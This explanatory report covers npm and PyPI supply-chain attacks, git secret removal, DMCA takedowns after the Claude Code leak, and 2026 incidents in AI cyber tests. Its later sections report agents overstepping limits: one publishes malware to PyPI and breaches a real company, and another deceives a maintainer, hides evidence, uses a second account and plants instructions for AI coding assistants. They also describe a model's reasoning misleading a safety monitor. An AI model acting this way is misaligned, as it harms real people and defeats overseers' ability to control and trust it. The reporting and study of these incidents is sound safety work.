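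In its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised organisations to require phishing-resistant logins, watch for unusual network traffic, remove GitHub apps they didn't need, and audit their stored secrets. These measures concern users' own accounts and machines, which npm can't clean up.

When secrets are stolen, a registry can cancel only the tokens it issued. PyPI found some of its own tokens in repositories that the npm worm had exposed, and revoked them. It saw no evidence that anyone had misused them. But PyPI can't cancel a company's database password or cloud account keys.

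### LiteLLM and Telnyx, March 2026

The harmful releases of litellm were downloaded 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes. Three days later, on 27 March, attackers published two harmful releases of telnyx, another PyPI package, used for telephone services. PyPI traces both attacks to the compromised Trivy scanner. Quarantining litellm had stopped installs of its harmful releases, but it couldn't protect telnyx, whose publishing access had also leaked.

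The telnyx releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI gives no download count for them. The first report came after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and quarantine took almost another two hours.

PyPI's system quarantined telnyx automatically because warnings from trusted reporters carried enough weight to trigger it. PyPI quarantined litellm 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report. The automatic quarantine of telnyx was no faster, perhaps because the system had to wait for more reports, but automation may save an administrator from having to act at night.

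PyPI's staff worked with both projects to remove the harmful releases and replace their tokens. Both projects also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI gives build services short-lived tokens that an attacker can't store and use months later.

None of this helped users who had already installed the packages, because the malware had sent their passwords and files to a remote server. Datadog, a software monitoring company, advised users to assume that every secret on an affected machine was exposed. It also told them to look for remaining malware and unusual network traffic, not just the package.

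### ChainDrop and later attacks

In a larger attack on 4 August 2026, a new variant of Shai-Hulud, nicknamed ChainDrop, started in keyv 6.0.0 and spread to hundreds of npm packages. Datadog's *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) puts the release of keyv 6.0.0 at 09:35 UTC, an hour and 44 minutes before OSV published its advisory. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) found that at 11:16, npm still labelled eight of the first 11 malicious releases "latest". Anyone who installed those packages without specifying a version would still have received the malware.

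Estimates of the attack's size vary widely. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) counted 2,212 harmful releases of 444 packages in under four hours. The security company Aikido counted at least 1,381 releases across 868 packages. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reported that nobody could yet reproduce Aikido's total from a complete public list. Another company, SafeDep, had verified 353 releases of 79 packages in the registry itself. The true number is probably higher than SafeDep's, because the worm was still spreading while these companies were counting.

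Two days later, *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), from the Singapore government's CSA, put the number at over 1,300 releases. It said the affected packages had a combined 2 billion downloads a month, which reflects their normal popularity rather than how many people installed the malware.

The keyv release also carried a valid signed record of where it was built. The attackers had put their code in the source repository and used the project's own automated build, so the record was accurate. Trusted publishing also can't distinguish the maintainer from someone who controls the maintainer's build process.

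Removing the npm releases didn't clean the source repositories, where ChainDrop could add files that ran the malware again when a developer or an AI coding agent opened a copy of the project. A developer could remove the bad release from their computer and then be reinfected from a colleague's repository.

Another npm worm, testmetest, came to light in October 2026. ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that it seemed at first to affect only accounts run by the attackers. JFrog then found 42 infected repositories with 11 legitimate owners, up from the 26 where the researchers had initially found traces, and activity that went back to July. GitHub's code search had not indexed the malicious files because they were too large, which made it harder to tell what remained after the packages were found.

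Detection is sometimes much faster. On 8 October 2026, researchers found a harmful release of an npm package for Tensorlake, a service for running AI agents, about 11 minutes after publication. The package normally had around 12,000 downloads a week, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). At that rate, the release would have been downloaded about 13 times before detection, though npm needed more time to remove it.

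### How long does removal take?

PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 (PyPI, 2025). It dealt with 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days.

PyPI measured response times from when a package was reported rather than when it was uploaded. Its 2023 study also did this, using emails from people who had reported malware. Most got an answer within about eight hours, but PyPI excluded seven cases that had taken more than 14 days.

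Measuring removal time from the first report leaves out the time before anyone noticed the malware. Toda and Mori mention a PyPI package that stole passwords for cloud accounts from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024. If PyPI had removed it an hour after the first report, the removal would have counted as one of the fastest, even though the package had been online for more than three and a half years and downloaded 37,100 times.

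Times for individual attacks are hard to compare for the same reason, because they start and stop at different events.

| Case | Timed from | Timed until | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI reports in 2025 | Report | PyPI handled the report | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24; slowest 4 days |
| tensorlake | Publication | Detection | About 11 minutes |
| keyv 6.0.0 | Publication | OSV advisory | 1 hour 44 minutes |
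| litellm | Upload | Quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx | Upload | Quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| DuckDB packages | Publication | Deprecation | 7 to 9 hours |
| Package that stole cloud passwords | First appearance on PyPI | Discovery | About 3 years 8 months |

The attacks that took hours mostly involved popular packages, where many people and scanners were likely to notice a bad release. A little-used package can stay online much longer. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports that attackers had been publishing the eight packages with incomplete advisories since August 2023. The 40,000 downloads over those three years average only about 35 a day for all eight packages, and many may have come from mirrors and scanners.

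### Does fast removal keep the damage small?

PyPI argues that reducing the time malicious packages are available protects users and makes the registry less attractive to attackers. Semgrep credits the quick response with limiting the attack on the chalk and debug packages.

The argument works well for most malicious packages. PyPI says these are usually new projects with no users, so attackers have to trick people into installing them. This fits the very low download counts Zhou and colleagues found.

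Fast blocking is less effective for popular packages. Even if PyPI had blocked the harmful litellm releases after 11 minutes, the time it took to detect the Tensorlake release, they would already have been downloaded about 8,600 times. Many of those downloads may have been repeated builds or scanners, but a single build server with a publishing token is enough to start another attack.

Quick removal only partly explains why the chalk and debug attack did so little harm. The malicious code worked only if a developer built it into a website and a visitor then made a cryptocurrency payment there. Malware that steals passwords during installation needs no further step, so it could have done far more damage in the same time.

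Some slow takedowns involve widely downloaded packages. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of downloads. The package avoided the installation scripts that many scanners watch and hid its harmful code in the part that ran later.

Users can reduce their exposure by waiting before they install new releases. An installer with a three-day cooldown would have skipped the harmful releases of litellm, telnyx and keyv, since each was discovered within hours. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has waited three days before proposing ordinary updates, though it still proposes security fixes immediately. A cooldown can't help with a malicious package that stays unnoticed for years, and it works only if somebody examines new releases during the wait. In the litellm attack, users sent in 13 of the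 warnings. If most users waited three days, registries would depend more heavily on scanners to find the next malicious release.

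## Can leaked code or secrets be withdrawn from a public repository?

The owner of a public repository can remove a leaked file from it, but not from other people's copies. The owner can make a leaked password useless by replacing it. If source code leaks, the owner can only use copyright law to get copies removed from websites that cooperate, as Anthropic did in 2026 after it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool.

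### Why deleting a file leaves its content in place

Most public repositories use git, a program that records a project's history. Each time programmers save a set of changes, git creates a commit, which is a snapshot of the project's files that links to the previous one.

If the add-one function's author commits a file containing a database password, then deletes the file and commits again, the password is gone from the newest snapshot but remains in the earlier one, which anyone can open from the project's history on GitHub.

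To remove the password, the author has to rewrite that history. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends a tool called git-filter-repo, which makes new versions of the affected commits without the file. The author then overwrites the repository on GitHub with the new history.

Git identifies each commit by a hash that depends on its content and on the commit before it. Removing a file from the history therefore changes the hash of the commit that added it and of every commit after that. Tools that refer to the old hashes stop working. The change can also attract attention, because anyone with an older copy can compare the two histories and quickly find what the author removed.

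A colleague can bring the password back by accident. Programmers usually work on a clone, a complete copy of the repository and its history on their own computer. If a colleague updates a clone made before the rewrite in the usual way and uploads the result, the old commits return to GitHub. GitHub considers this a high risk and advises colleagues to discard their old clones or clean them carefully.

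### Copies on GitHub and in archives

The old commit may remain on GitHub even if every colleague cooperates. The project's history no longer leads to it, but GitHub may still show a cached page to anyone who enters the commit's hash in the web address. The commit can also remain in a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), because authors can't overwrite GitHub's record of the request. GitHub's support staff can remove the cached pages and the references in pull requests, then erase the data from storage.

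An author who has published a password first has to make sure that no fork, a copy of the repository under another user's GitHub account, contains it. The author has to ask each fork's owner to remove the data, but GitHub doesn't provide the owners' contact details, and the password can stay online if even one owner never answers.

GitHub stores forks of the same project together to avoid duplicating files, so people can sometimes open a commit from one repository through another. BeyondMachines' *GitHub deleted data is not really deleted* (2024) explains that this applies even to commits from deleted or private repositories. If someone forks a public project, commits a password to the fork and then deletes the fork, anyone who knows the commit's hash may still be able to open the commit through the original project. Hashes often appear in links and build logs.

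Deleting the whole repository doesn't solve the problem either, as The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* warns researchers.

Some copies are outside GitHub. Software Heritage, an archive that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, collects public source code from GitHub and other hosts so that it stays available if the original disappears. It copies a project's history along with its current files, so if the author has deleted the password file but not rewritten the history, the archive can still copy the password on its next visit. The author would then have to ask both GitHub and the archive to remove it.

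### Why a secret has to be replaced

GitHub tells owners to revoke or replace an exposed password or token first. A thief can use a database password only while the database accepts it, so changing it makes every copy useless, including those the owner doesn't know about. GitHub adds that this may be enough, and that rewriting the repository's history may not be worth the trouble. The owner should still check who used the database while the password was public.

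GitHub's support staff help remove sensitive data only if replacing passwords or tokens wouldn't remove the risk. A customer's medical record would presumably qualify. The staff don't remove data that isn't sensitive, and the procedure isn't meant for copyright complaints.

A company can't make leaked source code useless by releasing a new version the next day, because the leaked copy will still show how most of the program works.

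### How a copyright takedown works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, gives copyright owners a way to have copies removed without first going to court. It protects a website from liability for its users' infringements if the website follows a set procedure for complaints. Websites have good reason to cooperate, because a single infringement claim can cost up to $150,000 in damages, according to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*.

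The copyright owner sends GitHub a notice identifying the original work and the copies, and swears under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate. GitHub checks that the notice meets the minimum legal requirements but doesn't judge who is right. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it. If it covers only some files, the repository's owner gets about one business day to remove them. If the owner doesn't, GitHub disables the whole repository, because it can't block individual files.

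A user who thinks the complaint is mistaken can send a counter notice. GitHub then restores the repository after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court, so someone who has done nothing wrong can lose access to a project for two weeks.

When GitHub disabled a repository over a copyright complaint, it used to disable the repository's forks too. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) ended this practice. Copyright owners now have to name each fork they object to, because a fork may contain different code or its owner may have a legal right to use the material.

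GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories, because it would be hard to review every repository. The copyright owner can state that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most infringe to the same extent as the original. GitHub may then disable the entire network, including forks that nobody has examined.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm. The company normally distributes the program as compressed code that is hard to read, but this release also included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* gives the file's size as 59.8 MB.

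Reports differ on how the source map exposed the code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that people could reconstruct the original code from the file itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. If Axios is right, Anthropic had to block access to that archive as well as remove the npm release.

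The leak contained about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Claude Code leak*. Anthropic said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the team had made a mistake in a manual step of its release process.

Anthropic removed the release from npm within hours, though accounts differ on exactly when. A post on X that claimed to link to the code had more than 30 million views. Developers soon copied the code to GitHub, where a user called nirholas put it in a repository that many others forked.

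Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice the same evening. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that the notice named nirholas's repository and nearly 100 forks. Anthropic also stated in the notice that all or most of the forks were infringing, so GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories.

Anthropic had used the same exception a year earlier. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a similar leak in February 2025. GitHub disabled 438 repositories in response to a notice from Anthropic dated 10 March 2025, which GitHub (2025) published in its record of takedowns.

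In 2026, many of the people affected had never copied the leaked code. Anthropic has an official public repository for Claude Code, where users can report bugs and propose fixes, and GitHub's terms allow users to fork any public repository. A developer known as Theo lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for the tool. PiunikaWeb reported that another developer's fork contained only skills, examples and documentation.

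The most likely explanation is that nirholas's repository was in the same fork network as Anthropic's official one. If so, a takedown of the whole network would have included forks of both.

Cherny said Anthropic hadn't intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it. Anthropic narrowed its request to nirholas's repository and 96 forks, about 1.2 percent of the repositories GitHub had disabled. GitHub reversed the takedown of the rest.

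Several accounts of the episode are misleading. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* treats all the disabled repositories as copies or adaptations of the leaked code, but it isn't clear how many of the 8,100 repositories contained the code. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, counts 8,100 notices, while Ars Technica describes one.

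The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown an abuse and said it was "neither OK, nor legal" to file one against something that doesn't infringe copyright. His point about legality is doubtful. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, the law provides for damages when someone knowingly makes a false claim, and Cherny described this one as a mistake. Even so, people lost access to their work. The exception for large networks makes such mistakes likely, because it relies on a sample of forks.

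### What the takedown couldn't reach

The notice applied only to GitHub. Anyone who had downloaded the code could keep it on their own computer, where Anthropic couldn't find it, or upload it to a host that ignores such notices. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, reports that people had already stored copies on decentralised platforms that ignore them. That is plausible, but the blog is weak evidence for it.

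Within hours of the leak, a developer named Sigrid Jin used an AI tool to translate the program into Python and published the result as claw-code. Dykema's *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, reports that 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked the project in a day. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted on Slashdot (2026), the programmer rewrote the code to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The Python version was still online two weeks after the leak.

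It is unclear whether Anthropic could have a rewrite like this removed. Copyright protects how code is written but not what it does, so anyone may write a new program with the same functions. The safest way to do this is a clean-room rewrite, in which one group describes what the program does and another group, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description.

By Dykema's account, the AI tool that produced Jin's versions worked from the leaked code itself, although the blog post calls them clean-room rewrites that Anthropic "can't touch". US copyright law gives owners control over adaptations of their work, so a close translation into another programming language may still infringe. A court would have to compare the two programs to decide.

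AI makes it harder to judge whether rewritten code is independent of the original. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library, rewrote it with Claude to change its licence. Claude's training data very likely included the old code, so it is debatable whether the model could produce an independent version. Willison leaned towards accepting the rewrite but found the arguments on both sides credible.

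Anthropic's own copyright claim may also have limits, because Claude Code is reportedly 90 percent AI-generated and US law protects only works with human authors. Dykema says Anthropic may still hold copyright in the program, with "significant caveats". If Jin sent a counter notice, Anthropic might have to show in court which parts people wrote.

People who read the leaked code also found an unreleased agent called Kairos, designed to run continuously, and a system that recorded when users swore or seemed frustrated. The cybersecurity firm Tanium warned that attackers could learn how the tool handles local files and how its safeguards work. Competitors could compare the code with their own, as Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* points out, and copyright doesn't stop them from using the ideas in it.

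### Takedowns of large fork networks

Complaints against popular projects account for a large share of the repositories GitHub disables. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* puts the total for 2025 at 2,661 notices and 47,228 repositories, or about 18 repositories per notice. GitHub disabled almost half of these repositories in August and November, probably because of a few complaints against projects with many forks.

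In November 2026, a single takedown notice affected more than twice as many GitHub repositories as all the notices of 2025 combined. It concerned Wand-Enhancer, a program that unlocks the paid features of a tool for cheating in single-player games. According to Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, the notice listed four files but also stated that all or most of the forks infringed, and GitHub applied it to the entire network of 102,000. The network was so large because the project offered no ready-made download and instructed users to build the program in their own fork.

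The developer deleted the four files and removed them from the project's history. The main repository was online later that month with about 1,100 forks, and the ones Van der Sar checked seemed to be new. At least some of the older forks were still disabled, so cleaning up the original project doesn't necessarily restore its forks.

These forks were more likely to contain the disputed material than forks of Anthropic's official repository, because users had made them to build the program. The same is probably true of the forks of two unauthorised PC versions of the game GTA6. *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請* (松本, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled both versions and about 6,100 forks after the game's publisher, Take-Two, sent a new takedown request.

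### Code under an open licence

Anthropic could demand the removal of the leaked copies because it never gave anyone permission to make them. An author who publishes under an open-source licence has given that permission in advance and, as with left-pad, can't cancel it by deleting the code.

The author can release future versions under a stricter licence, but this generally doesn't affect versions that people already have. GitHub asks copyright owners to check the licence before they complain, because code that carries their copyright notice may be on the site under a valid open-source licence.

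Many open-source licences, however, allow people to republish the code only if they keep the author's name and the licence text with it. If someone removes these and presents the code as their own, the author can send a takedown notice. The copier can usually settle the matter by restoring the missing text, so even a successful complaint may leave the code online.

An open licence is also valid only if the person who granted it had the right to do so. If an employee uploads an employer's private code and adds an open-source licence without permission, the employer can still demand the removal of every copy. People who copied the code in good faith may then lose their repositories.

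## What happened when AI agents published code without permission?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a command line or an online account, over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent that can fill in a web form can also register an account and publish code. In 2026, agents did this without permission during security tests that were supposed to involve only made-up companies. One uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 outside systems ran it. Another tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the maintainer refused it.

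### A security test with an open internet connection

Anthropic tests how well its models can break into computer systems. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which models broke into real organisations' systems during such exercises.

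Irregular, a security testing company, ran the test environment. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online from the start. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that the models hadn't "escaped".

Only one of the three cases involved publishing code. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies to selected organisations for security work, had to hack a fictional company. In a document for the company's new developers, it found an instruction to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model decided to publish a package under that name, hide code in it to steal passwords and keys, and wait for the company's simulated staff to install it. An attacker had taken over the deleted name pingdomv3 in much the same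 way.

Anthropic published a fuller assessment on 9 September, which divides the session into 1,881 actions. The model reached the internet at about the 30th action and had settled on its plan by the 69th, but it didn't publish the package until about the 1,400th. It spent much of the time in between trying to open a PyPI account, delayed for hours by ordinary sign-up checks. It needed an email address, and the first email services it tried required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency and other money to pay for a number, failed, and eventually found an email provider with fewer requirements.

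The model then published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, including one belonging to a security company that routinely checks new packages for malware. Code hidden in the package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. The model had no information about the company when it uploaded the package.

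### Who stopped what

PyPI's own security systems acted first and removed the package automatically, which ended new installs from the registry. In July, Anthropic said the package had been online for roughly an hour. In September it gave the time as about 90 minutes, then corrected this a day later to less than an hour. A mirror that updates once a day would have had at most a 4 percent chance of copying the package in that time.

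The removal couldn't recover the credentials the code had already sent out. It also didn't stop the model, which began preparing another malicious package and was still working on it when the session reached its time limit. No person intervened. Anthropic later said it had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

Anthropic found the incident only after another company had disclosed a similar one. On 21 July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations and began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It had identified all three cases by 24 July.

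On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations, although it could reach only two of the three at first. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion. It also gave PyPI the technical details.

That search missed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of another model broke into a stranger's machine without publishing any code. Anthropic discovered it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

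It isn't known how long the security company's stolen credentials remained usable. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the upload date, so the security company may have received its warning days or months after PyPI removed the package.

One possible match is a PyPI package called anthropickit. OSV's *MAL-2026-5755* (2026), an advisory from 14 June, describes how the package stole keys and passwords during installation. If this was the model's package, the security company waited about six weeks for its warning. The match is unconfirmed because the advisory lists only one version and doesn't mention a link to a test, while Anthropic counts three versions and doesn't name the package in either report.

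### Fifteen security scanners

The day after Anthropic's first report, Sharma argued in *Anthropic Incident* (2026) that the 15 systems had installed the package because they treated anything on PyPI as safe. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells a service that screens new packages, and the installs seemed to show why customers need one.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view and believed that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to see what they do. If that is right, no ordinary developer or build server is known to have run the code.

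Nothing depended on the model's package, so no version range could select it, and the only developers told to install it were fictional. By contrast, many projects already used litellm when its harmful releases appeared.

The scanners may have helped to end the incident if reports from their operators triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine, but Anthropic doesn't mention any such reports.

One of the 15 companies still suffered a real break-in. Anthropic thinks the company's malware scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install. Sharma advises against keeping credentials worth stealing on a machine that exists to run suspicious code, and that advice holds regardless of who ran the package.

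The case shows that an agent can open an account, publish malware, collect credentials and use them without human help. It shows much less about how many people such an attack would reach, because the model chose a package name that almost nobody would request. If the exercise had led it to a deleted name that people still requested often, such as jaydebeapi3, the same code could have run on thousands of developers' machines.

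### Operational failure or a fault in the model?

In July, Anthropic called the three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. An alignment failure would mean the model itself tends to behave in ways its developers don't want.

Anthropic had several reasons for this view. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they were offline, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website didn't prove that they were on the real internet. None of the models had pursued a goal of its own, and the newest of the three had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. But Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior".

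In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models. It now saw signs that the models had engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September assessment confirmed both faults, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also retracted part of its July argument, admitting that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

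Mythos 5 writes out its reasoning before acting, and Anthropic could read what it wrote during the session. At the 81st action, it wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the issuers of the websites' security certificates and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The certificates were genuine, and the year was correct. When the scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

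To test whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the session on its own. The copies attributed 79 percent of the pieces to real systems. During the session, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions.

Anthropic also paused the record at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88 percent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 percent by the 250th action and close to zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger.

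In other tests, the researchers replayed parts of the session and added signs that the connection was real, such as genuine certificate details, just before the model committed to the upload. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before.

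The model changed its behavior only when the researchers inserted a line stating unambiguously that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line in place, the model never used its original route to upload the package, but in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch also worked, but the effect soon wore off. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40 percent when it took three turns in between.

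Anthropic's July explanation covers how the model reached PyPI, but not why it continued. A closed network would have prevented the upload, and a blunt warning did stop the original plan, so the model doesn't seem to have been determined to attack real people. However, a human tester who suspected that a target was real would be expected to stop and ask, while Mythos 5 went ahead about equally often with or without that suspicion. Real systems are rarely labelled as real, so a model that needs to be told that a target is real will sometimes attack one.

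When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the newest model had broken off its attack, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. Its stopping in the original session may have been luck, so that example is also less reassuring than it had seemed.

Anthropic couldn't trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in Mythos 5's training. It had trained two versions of the model, only one of them with exercises on impossible tasks. These exercises rewarded the model for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. Anthropic released the version trained without them because its employees found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

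Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a language-model-based monitoring system that Anthropic ran over the record of the session. The system flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5 had written so often that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the system flagged about 50 percent. Anthropic expects that the filters on its publicly available models would have blocked the session at the start, but it had switched them off for the test.

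In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates don't predict everyday behaviour, because the software that ran the simulations tried to provoke the models. In these tests, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

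All of these results come from Anthropic, which makes the model and relied heavily on language models to grade the answers. Its attempts to read the model's internal activity gave only weak hints of doubts the model hadn't expressed. Anthropic has therefore agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, with access to Anthropic's records and employees for an initial eight weeks. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

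### The maintainer who refused an agent's code

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported another case in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had asked agents to break into a simulated company network. It had given them internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were off.

In 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One Mythos 5 agent took most of these actions, so the totals are a poor guide to how the two models compare.

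The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a GitHub project. The project and its maintainer had no connection to the test, but the repository's name happened to match a word from the exercise. The agent inferred that a machine in the simulated network would automatically install the software's updates, and it planned to take over that machine through a malicious update.

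The agent opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. If the maintainer had accepted it, the code could have infected anyone working on the project and anyone who later downloaded its installers. The PyPI package had no users of its own, but here a single approval would have given the agent access to an existing project's users.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied it and replaced the code with a variant. It rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer closed the request without merging the code.

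The agent tried to reach AI coding assistants as well as people. It hid instructions in a GitHub discussion for any assistant that might read the page and run the agent's code.

AISI learned of this on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

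Some of what the agents had posted was still on GitHub after AISI stopped them, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove it and notify the users involved. One agent had left public messages that offered to cooperate with others on the same exercise and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and followed these messages. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public.

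GPT-5.6 Sol's other unsanctioned action was easier to reverse. It made attack code available to the public internet from a server inside its own test environment. The setup didn't work, there is no evidence that any outside system connected to it, and the server disappeared when the test ended. AISI could withdraw that code by shutting down its own machine, but it depended on GitHub to remove the material posted there.

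The test may have encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agents to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, and nobody had told them not to deceive people online. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

As in the PyPI case, the agent considered whether its surroundings were real. It reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", as quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

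AISI and Anthropic published further findings on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the session from one point and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after repeated messages that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

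That makes the PyPI replays less reassuring, since one clear statement had been enough to stop the original upload in those tests. The two sets of tests used different sessions and messages, so they don't contradict each other. But they suggest that an operator can't rely on stopping an agent like this one by telling it the truth. AISI also saw other models carry out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulated tests, so the problem isn't confined to Mythos 5.

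## What would keep an agent's publishing mistake recoverable

Halting an agent stops it from publishing anything more, but a release already online stays there until the registry's staff or someone with access to the account removes it. The most reliable safeguards therefore act before the upload.

### Halted at minute 5, hour 5 or hour 80

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up an internal tool, and the agent publishes the tool, private code included, as a new package on a public registry. An engineer notices and stops the agent five minutes later.

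On npm, the owner can unpublish the package immediately because it is less than 72 hours old and no other package depends on it. On PyPI, the owner can delete it, but the file stays available at its direct address until an administrator removes it. On either registry, the code may stop being secret before the package is removed. npm has said that mirrors copy a new package within seconds. A PyPI mirror that updates once a day has about a 0.3 percent chance of copying the package in five minutes, but security companies' scanners may already have downloaded it.

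At hour 5, each registry's rules still apply as before, but there is more to clean up. The daily mirror now has a 21 percent chance of holding a copy. If the agent published a new version every half hour, the engineer has about ten releases to find, and any of them may contain the private code. The agent may also have split the tool into a library and a program that depends on it. npm doesn't allow the owner to unpublish the library while the program depends on it, so the owner has to unpublish the program first.

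By hour 80, npm's 72-hour period has passed, so the owner can unpublish the package only if it meets npm's stricter conditions for older packages. A new package that nobody uses will probably qualify, unless the agent added a second account as an owner. PyPI has no time limit, so the owner can still delete the package there, but the daily mirror has updated at least three times by then.

The private code stays public until someone removes the release, even if someone has already halted the agent. If the engineer halts the agent at minute 5 for an unrelated reason and nobody notices the package until hour 80, the code has been public for 80 hours.

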